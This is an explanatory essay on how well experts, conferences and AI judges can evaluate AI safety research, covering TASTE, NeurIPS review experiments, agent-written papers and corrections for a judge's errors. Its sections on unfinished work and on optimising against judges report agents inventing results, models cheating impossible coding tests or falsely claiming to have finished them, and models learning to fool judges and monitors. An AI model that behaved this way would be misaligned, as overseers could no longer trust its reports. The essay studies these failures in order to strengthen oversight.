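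For many of these pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the team picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal at random and compared the two. The higher score matched the benchmark's answer 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues report 83 per cent for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. They think the 77 per cent figure slightly understates agreement, because two people may use the same five-point scale differently. That figure also depends on which pairs they dropped, and other choices would have given between 70 and 82 per cent.

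Filtering like this is reasonable, since a test with random answers could not separate good judges from bad ones, but it changes what a high score would mean. Of 285 post-discussion comparisons between proposals for the same question, only 18, or about 6 per cent, met both conditions. Getting all 92 pairs right would have shown that a model can distinguish a proposal one confident researcher likes from one the same researcher doesn't, but not that it can choose between two proposals that both look decent. That choice is the harder part of deciding what to fund, and the researchers themselves did little better than chance at it.

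The benchmark's answers also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the outside researchers disagreed with the official answer, so a model that gave the majority's answer would lose a point on each. The team also chose its filters partly by checking that they raised agreement among these researchers, so a new group might agree somewhat less.

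Agreement among experts can even do harm when they are wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that unavoidable errors may be better if they vary, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time. All ten researchers in TASTE came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they may share research fashions as well as knowledge, and a benchmark that keeps only their clearest preferences would preserve both.

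### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight developers. Each model saw two proposals and the researchers' instructions, and had to predict which one the confident researcher had preferred.

| Accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| 58–60% | Fable 5 (60), Kimi K3 (59), Grok 4.5 (58) |
| 54–56% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (56), Opus 4.8 (55), Opus 4.5 (54) |
| 48–52% | Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max (52), Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 (51), Opus 4.7 (49), GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (48) |
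| 41–46% | GLM 5.2 (46), Opus 4.6 (45), Gemini 3.1 Pro (41) |

With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking means little. If 19 models had guessed independently at random, the best would typically have scored about 60 per cent, as Fable 5 did. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it has some skill. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both settings.

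Small changes in the test had large effects on scores. Opus 5 scored 51 per cent when it had to predict a researcher's preference and 62 per cent when it gave its own opinion. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, beat Opus 5 on the main measure, but its score fell from 56 to 40 per cent without the four most common proposals.

The models' answers also depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 points on average, although asking again in the same order changed it by 16. Fable 5's changed by only 4 points, whether or not the order was swapped. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score worse, even though the team averaged each model's answers over both orders.

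Many models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 judged 69 per cent of pairs correctly when the two proposals came from different questions and 31 per cent when they came from the same one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

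No model reached the researchers' 77 per cent, and most fell short by more than chance is likely to explain. The benchmark measures the models' distance from these researchers, so their distance from good judgement is less clear.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

Agreement is also low in machine learning research more broadly. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that both finished reviewing, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found 23 per cent disagreement in 2021. The 77 per cent agreement that Leike cited comes from this result.

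Most of that agreement is about which papers to reject. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2014, two committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have agreed 61 per cent of the time. The real ones agreed 74 per cent of the time, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By the same measure, the TASTE researchers were 6 per cent of the way there before discussion and a little over half of the way on the final pairs. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the 77 per cent agreement in TASTE is clearly not equivalent to the 77 per cent at NeurIPS.

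Later work suggests that these results were not flukes. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews at another conference, ICLR, and its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones did at NeurIPS in 2021. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports disagreement about quality even between co-authors of the same paper, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer about a paper's quality.

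To see where the inconsistency came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 for the part that reviewers shared, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for opinions that other reviewers did not share. After correcting for leniency, these unshared opinions therefore accounted for about half of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it includes anything reviewers have in common, so a mistake that every reviewer made would count as quality.

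Cortes and Lawrence also compared the review scores with a later outcome, which safety researchers mostly lack. After seven years, the scores of 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones. Citations partly measure popularity, and the accepted papers' similar scores make any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for Leike's plan, which depends more on reviewers rejecting bad work than on their recognising the best.

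### Ideas before and after the work

A reviewer who scores a proposal is forecasting how the research will turn out, and doing the research tests that forecast. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for 43 ideas about language models, six of them on safety. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts.

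Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea without saying where it came from. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

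| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI ideas therefore lost their early lead, but the study doesn't establish whether they were worse than the human ideas.

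The results for individual ideas are more troubling for anyone who relies on expert review. The average human idea kept most of its score, but in most cases the first reviewers' scores for the proposals were only weakly correlated with the second group's scores for the projects. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The first reviewers' preferences were therefore of little help in predicting which projects the second group would like.

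Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may write better proposals. In December 2025, the TASTE team entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Fellows programme, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them. The team had picked the two from 40 candidates, so the result shows what an AI can produce with human selection. It also shows only how the proposals looked on paper. TASTE itself has this second limit too, because nobody carried out its 135 proposals to see which were worth doing.

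### When can expert intuition be trusted?

In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out conditions for trusting expert intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements tend to be good. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

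How well safety research does on this test depends on what the expert has to judge. A researcher who guesses why a training run failed usually finds out within hours whether the guess was right, and similar faults come up often, so that kind of judgement should be good.

Choosing between research proposals is a less favourable setting for learning good judgement. Some patterns hold, such as vague plans tending to go wrong, but feedback is slow. Projects in the Fellows programme last four months, so someone with four years of experience, the most anyone in TASTE had, could have finished about a dozen projects of that length one after another. Researchers also learn from other people's projects, but hardly anyone carries out the proposals that reviewers reject, so reviewers rarely discover that they turned down a good one.

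Judging whether a result will hold for a much more capable model meets neither condition. Patterns that researchers learned on old models may not hold for new ones, and Griffin considers the feedback that would correct a mistaken judgement too dangerous to seek. Experience may make experts more confident here without making them more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point, citing Kahneman and Klein.

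TASTE provides limited evidence on the warning about confidence. Before discussion, weakly confident researchers agreed with outsiders almost as often as strongly confident ones did (56 per cent of the time versus 59 per cent). Confidence predicted agreement only after the researchers had heard someone else's objections, and agreement does not guarantee that a judgment is correct.

I would therefore give different weights to an expert's judgments within a single review. A safety researcher who says that an experiment has a flawed control group is probably right, but their view that the finding will apply to the next three generations of models deserves much less weight, however long they have worked in the field.

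### Two papers that agents wrote

Beyond the general difficulties of reviewing, research may be harder to judge when an AI has done it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

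One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power.

The AIs did the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People only fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the detection paper got 1, and both reviewers were confident in their scores.

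The agents failed mainly in judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent planned about 40 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The detection agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Someone writing a safety case would make the same error if they concluded that a model has no dangerous tendencies because a few tests found none.

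The agents could ask other AI models for reviews, and over fifteen rounds their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the points that the human experts later raised, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw mostly the same failures, although that agent did find a realistic dataset. The evidence is still thin. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited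 that model's ability to do this kind of research.

The team had asked twelve of its own collaborators for predictions beforehand. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but on average they were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick results, but the team found no evidence of this.

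The reviewers recognised bad work easily, but they had already spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours could establish whether an AI's finding is correct, new and useful. If reliable review requires someone who has already done the research, it does not save much labour.

### Reports of unfinished work

Reviewers also need to know whether an agent accurately reported its work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to check its subordinates' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

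Developers' own tests show that misreporting can be common when models are given impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues quote two system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of attempts. The figures measure different behaviour, so they do not show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

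Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but research includes many that nobody has recognised as impossible. Suppose a model completes every feasible task and falsely claims success on 29 per cent of the impossible ones. About 3 per cent of its claims of success will be false if one task in ten is impossible, and about 22 per cent if half are. The model would thus be much less trustworthy on ambitious research than on routine work, and evaluators could not learn this from its record on routine work.

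A reviewer can often catch a false claim about code by running the program. An agent's false claim that it read 300 transcripts and found nothing worrying is harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to read at least some of the transcripts.

### Does AI authorship make review harder?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Some of these reasons have much stronger evidence than others.

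The best-supported claim is that AI research is more correlated, which was also Pfau's concern. Agents often settled on similar ideas in both the April and August experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues saw two models from different companies fail in much the same way. These results show that agents behave alike, but they don't yet show a shared error getting past reviewers. Such an error would do the most damage when somebody combines many findings into one estimate of risk.

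There is also decent evidence about the effects of volume, though most of it comes from human reviewing. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, more generous and less confident, as one would expect if hurried reviewers check less. The TASTE researchers had about six minutes per proposal and often misread the proposals. Volume also gives bad work more chances to be accepted. A paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected had a roughly 17 or 18 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, so someone who submitted ten such papers could expect nearly two acceptances. Agents can easily produce work in those numbers. The August experiment produced 1,601 methods, and reading each for an hour would take a person about a working year.

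The evidence that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers miss is only indirect. The AI ideas that impressed reviewers but disappointed in practice fit this claim, as do the false claims of finished work. But neither study separates the effect of such training from other causes, such as fluent writing or lack of ability. Researchers could isolate that effect by planting known errors in papers by models with and without this training and comparing how many of the errors reviewers miss. The agents in the case studies are a partial counterexample, since they gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

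The evidence for unfamiliar mistakes is mostly anecdotal. Bowkis and colleagues' main example, the file name from which a model can tell it is being tested, is hypothetical, although they cite research in which models identified a text's author from subtle clues. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the agent's choices "bizarre", but their oddness made them easier to notice. Strange errors are dangerous mainly where reviewers don't think to look, and we can't count those errors by studying the ones reviewers caught.

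There is no good evidence yet for the fifth reason, that AI research may rest on arguments people cannot follow. Wen and colleagues understood all the methods their agents found. The papers in the case studies were hard to read because their prose was dense and heavily qualified, but their ideas were fairly simple. For now, a reviewer who rejects an argument that no one can follow probably misses little of value. The reviewer will miss more if AI systems start to have good ideas that they cannot explain, and may then struggle to tell a deep argument from a muddled one.

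## When can an AI judge be trusted?

When no program can score a piece of research and there are too few experts to read it, developers often ask another AI model to judge it. The AI judge receives the work and instructions, usually a rubric listing what good work must contain, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Safety researchers use AI judges to grade models' answers, rate behaviour in audits (as Chen and colleagues did with Petri), check whether an agent has replicated an experiment, and review papers.

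*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine learning papers, and uses a language model as the judge. The developers wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric splits the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these small requirements. For each one, the judge ranks the agent's files by relevance, reads the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files, and decides whether the agent met the requirement. The final score is a weighted average of these decisions.

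The rubric replaces one vague question with hundreds of fairly precise ones. It also shifts much of the judgement to the people who wrote it, because the judge can't penalise a mistake that no requirement covers.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate an AI judge is. Sensitivity is the share of sound work that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unsound work that it rejects. To estimate them, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of work for which they know the correct verdicts from a source other than the judge.

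The share of work that a judge accepts usually differs from the share that is sound, because the judge misses some sound work and lets some unsound work through:

accepted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how uncertain the corrected figure is.

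Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 41 per cent of 1,000 papers. The true share of sound papers is (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.21/0.7, which is 30 per cent. The judge therefore accepts 270 of the 300 sound papers and 140 of the 700 unsound ones, so only about 66 per cent of the 410 accepted papers are sound. The correction gives the right number of sound papers, but it does not identify which 140 of the accepted papers are unsound.

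An acceptance is weaker evidence that a paper is sound when sound papers are rare. If only 5 per cent of the papers were sound, the same judge would accept 235 papers, of which 45 (19 per cent) would be sound. The judge is therefore less useful for assessing ambitious ideas, most of which fail.

The corrected figure also depends on the calibration set. If researchers estimated the specificity of 0.8 from only 50 unsound papers, the real value could easily be between about 0.69 and 0.91. The true share could then be between 17 and 40 per cent.

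A weaker judge makes the corrected figure more uncertain. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance of the corrected figure grows with the inverse square of this denominator, so halving it from 0.7 to 0.35 quadruples the variance. The paper also reports that researchers routinely publish judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval.

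### Work that aims to please the judge

A judge's error rates apply to a particular kind of work and can change when the work changes. Suppose a developer trains its research model against the judge in the example. The share of sound papers stays at 30 per cent, but the model learns to make unsound papers look better, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The judge now accepts 62 per cent of the papers. If the developer applies the correction with the old specificity, it will wrongly conclude that training has raised the share of sound papers from 30 to 60 per cent. Only 44 per cent of the accepted papers are now sound, down from 66 per cent before the training.

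Resubmitting work can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose the judge's mistakes are random, so that each draft of an unsound paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance. An author who can submit ten drafts then has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, which in effect lowers the specificity from 0.8 to 0.11. Some agents in the August experiment on alignment failures resubmitted methods for this reason. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, resubmitting doesn't help, but a model in training can learn to exploit the mistake.

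Some evidence suggests that AI judges do worse on AI-written work even when nobody has optimised it to score well. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether AI judges could replace a human reviewer in grading solutions to German legal cases. A judge needed 0.5 to pass. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on solutions from language models. Agreement on whether the result was correct also fell, from a correlation of 0.76 to 0.62. Judges could plausibly do even worse on work from a model trained against them.

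Using one set of the judge's error rates to correct scores for several models is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines this practice. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's style, a shared correction leaves that model's advantage in place. Researchers need cases whose correct verdict is known from each model they compare.

### Finding known errors in papers

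One way to measure specificity is to give a judge papers with known errors. Researchers can plant the errors or collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) planted errors in papers from two fields, including 45 citation errors in each field. A reader who knows the field could notice the ones that credited a well-known method to the wrong paper, but would have to open the cited paper to notice the ones that changed a number or dropped a condition from a cited result. SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system that looks up and reads the cited papers, found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7 per cent.

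Three language models without tools found 16.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics but 47.4 per cent in machine learning. About a quarter of the difference arose because more of the machine learning errors were of a kind that a knowledgeable reader could notice, and the rest came from the models' greater familiarity with machine learning. With the same mix of errors as in astrophysics, the models would still have found 39.6 per cent of the machine learning errors. SKEPTHICAL did about equally well in both fields. Much safety research is close to machine learning, but a model's training can't include results that appeared afterwards, so a judge of new research probably needs to look things up.

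*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that every system had trouble detecting omissions. A missing control experiment, for instance, leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to find. Omissions often matter most in a risk assessment.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make, and in this study nobody checked all 100 by hand. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) plants errors more systematically. A program extracts a map of each paper's contents and uses it to control the type of each error and grade its severity. *Beyond Imitation* also points out that two earlier studies used prompts designed to extract errors. Such prompts test whether a model can find an error when asked to look for one, but the model might not mention that error in an ordinary review.

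SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, uses real errors that the papers' authors acknowledged or that appear in retraction notices. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports results on 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 faulty equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2 per cent). Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent).

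The tool divides a paper into parts and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each part with access to the whole paper, and a final agent combines their reports and searches the web for signs of invented papers or theorems. In a paper on Banach spaces, a single model call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that disproved the main theorem.

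*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), the original SPOT paper, reported a best result of 21.1 per cent, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Google's. The 2025 grader required exact keywords, while Google's accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. One of the Google authors audited its grades, and Google was testing its own product. The improvement from 16 errors to 26 is better evidence because it comes from the same papers and the same grader.

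All 26 papers contained an error, so the test could not show how often the tool would report an error in a sound paper. A report counted as correct if it identified the known error, even if it also raised false ones. Some models find fault with almost everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90 per cent of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. Many of the articles may well have had flaws, but a verdict that is nearly always the same provides almost no information about any one article.

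Authors who tried an earlier version of Google's tool before submitting papers to two conferences provide some evidence on its false alarms. Only 55.8 per cent of respondents at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and 64.8 per cent at ICML, a machine learning conference, found its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, though over 90 per cent at both found it helpful. Jayaram and colleagues received 857 responses after the tool had reviewed more than 4,700 papers, so people who liked it may be overrepresented. Authors know their own work well and can quickly dismiss a mistaken complaint. A developer using the tool to screen research that nobody on its staff has read would find such mistakes much harder to spot.

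### Grading replications

A judge of replications can examine code and results as well as prose. AI systems have also become good at rerunning published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Rerunning the code can confirm that a paper's numbers follow from its data, but not that the experiment was well designed.

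Deciding whether someone has replicated a paper from scratch takes more judgement. *PaperBench* compared its judge's grades with human grades for every requirement in partial replications of five papers. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human grades and what it cost to grade one paper.

| Model behind the judge | Accuracy | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84% | $830 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
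| o1-mini | 81% | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | $8 |
| Random guessing | 48% | $0 |

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper, so the developers used o3-mini as the judge for their main results. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the developers expected later judges to be more accurate.

A judge with an average accuracy of 83 per cent may be much more accurate on some submissions than on others. If the judge had wrongly accepted 17 per cent of unmet requirements in every submission, even an agent that achieved nothing would have scored about 17 per cent. The weakest agent in the main experiment scored only 2.6 per cent, so the judge must have been much more than 83 per cent accurate on nearly empty submissions. It probably makes most of its mistakes on work that almost meets a requirement. Better agents produce more work of that kind, so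 the judge's error rate may rise as the agents improve.

### Judging behaviour in audits

An audit judge reads a conversation and decides whether the model under test misbehaved. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with requests that violate research integrity, checked its judges against people. Two AI judges reached the same decision on 96.3 per cent of 20,548 responses. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Each pair of people agreed on between 90.5 and 93.2 per cent of these, and all three agreed on 88.3 per cent.

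Covert requests were the hardest to judge. The two AI judges disagreed 7.6 per cent of the time on these requests, about twice as often as overall. Agreement among the people, and between the AI judges and the people, was also lowest on them. This benchmark tests covert requests by users, whereas auditors worry more about covert behaviour by the model. But judges that have trouble with one may well have trouble with the other, and a high overall agreement rate would not reveal it.

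In a Petri audit, the conversations are longer and the judge rates them from 1 to 10. The SciIntBench results therefore don't establish that a fall in a Petri rating, such as those in the August experiment, reflects a difference people would notice. Researchers could test this by having people rate a sample of the conversations without knowing which model produced them or how the judge rated them.

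People's agreement with an AI judge is weaker evidence that it is right if they see its answer before forming their own. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an AI judge's score and reasoning on 254 criteria and marked 97.5 per cent of the judgements as reasonable. But someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may accept a well-argued 8 as reasonable.

### Order, length and family

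Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern, such as favouring whichever piece of work comes first. Several models in TASTE were sensitive to order, and *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites earlier work that found order effects and considerable randomness in judges of code. Researchers can ask the judge to compare the two pieces in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes. A judge that always prefers the first piece will then give no usable verdicts, which is better than giving wrong ones.

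An AI judge needs a separate test for whether it favors longer reports, because a longer report contains more material that might satisfy the rubric, even if the extra pages add nothing. Researchers can pad a report with restatements and see whether its score rises. If it does, a model trained on the judge's scores will learn to pad its reports.

A judge may also prefer writing from its own model family. *IdeaScientist* (2026) measured this bias with research proposals from nine systems. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It was larger for Claude 4.8, although Claude agreed most closely with the consensus of all the judges. The developers used Qwen as their main judge.

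IdeaScientist also had two human experts score 50 of the proposals. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the best three AI judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. IdeaScientist concludes that AI judges are a reasonable substitute for expert assessment. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. A third expert who agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. With only 50 proposals, however, the gap between 0.59 and 0.63 could easily be chance.

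*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared an AI judge with 50 people with graduate training, using ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with 68 per cent of the individual verdicts, and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with one another, which could mean either that it judges well or that it has learned what a typical expert says.

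### Claude's ratings of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

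Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Claude was therefore judging how much of the work Claude had done, and could be biased towards its own model family. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also fuzzy, because people may disagree about what counts as close direction. And an agent that documents its work thoroughly could appear to have done more of it than a person who writes little down.

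The February result was below 1 per cent, which would have been impossible if the rater had wrongly marked 10 per cent of other work as led by Claude. So the rise is probably real, unless the rating method changed. Its size is less certain, because there may have been much more borderline work by August. If the rater's sensitivity and specificity on the August work were both 0.9, for example, the corrected figure would be 20 per cent instead of 26.

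In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators assessed how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal Slack polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

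The assessment is itself hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. To validate the index directly, independent raters would have to score a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, so such a test should be possible.

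### What a judge needs before people rely on it

People who want to rely on a judge need to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems on similar work. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Reading those 50 shows how often the most serious alarms are justified, but checking only flagged transcripts can't show what the system missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help, though finding no problems in 300 of them would show only that the problem rate among unflagged transcripts is probably below 1 per cent. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, researchers also have to plant known cases and count how many the system catches.

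The judge should also be independent of the model that did the work, and adding more judges may not achieve this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 language models and three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. All 29 agreed closely on ten answers. On the other five, where the marking rules left a gap, one examiner disagreed with the other two. Most of the models sided with the majority and none reproduced the minority reading, so counting the models' votes would have made the question look settled. Kirgis and colleagues also saw models from two companies fail in similar ways, so a judge from another developer may be less independent than it seems. A judge that runs the code or reads the cited papers adds evidence that another reader of the same report would not.

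Resistance to optimisation is harder to establish, because it depends on which model is trying to get past the judge. Researchers can ask a strong model to write persuasive but unsound papers and measure the judge's specificity on those. They can also keep one judge out of training and use it only for the final check. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's do not, the author model has probably learned to score well with the training judge without writing sounder papers. This comparison fails if both judges miss the same flaws, and no test with today's models can rule out more effective deception by a later model.

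An AI judge should give the same work the same verdict each time, since an author can exploit random verdicts by resubmitting. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had models grade finance reports, checked whether each model gave the same label in three runs, and used unanimity among three models to decide which rubric items to keep. On 4,052 items, the models agreed with experienced financial analysts 84.8 per cent of the time, while the analysts agreed with each other 81.1 per cent of the time. Stability and agreement with people went together in this case, but a judge can be stable without agreeing with people, for example by rejecting everything.

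Finally, the judge should give reasons that a person can check. The counterexample from Google's tool meets this condition, because a mathematician can verify it without trusting the tool. The reasons also have to be few enough to read. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10 per cent chance of finding the critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 issues to find one that matters. An acceptance is harder to support, because the judge can list what it examined but can't show that there are no other errors. A rejection with a checkable reason therefore deserves more trust than an acceptance by the same judge. Debate, in which a second model looks for flaws in the first one's case, is one attempt to reduce this difference.

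### Discretion instead of verification

An opposing proposal from philosophy is that verification should not be the main condition for trusting a judge. It separates deciding what counts as misaligned behaviour from testing whether a model behaves that way. People can compare test results against a standard, but they have no such standard for deciding what counts as misaligned. To verify that a judge was fully aligned before asking it to help with that decision, they would already need to know what counts as misaligned.

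On this view, a judge mainly needs well-founded discretion. Principles of alignment are too general to settle every case, so somebody has to apply them sensibly to cases their writers did not foresee. The idea draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's account of officials who use discretion because their rules don't cover every exception. A judging model would have to meet three conditions. Its design must let it handle cases the rules leave open, it must handle unusual cases in a stable and predictable way, and people must be able to find and correct its mistakes.

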